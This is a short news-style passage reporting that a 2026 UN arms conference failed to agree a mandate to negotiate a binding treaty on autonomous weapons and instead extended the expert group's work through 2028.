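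Governments did not agree in November to begin negotiating a treaty, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Because the conference decides by consensus, their opposition was enough to block negotiations. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The conference instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

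The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in August the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General had renewed their 2023 appeal for rules by the end of 2026. Under the new timetable, governments will miss that deadline by at least two years.
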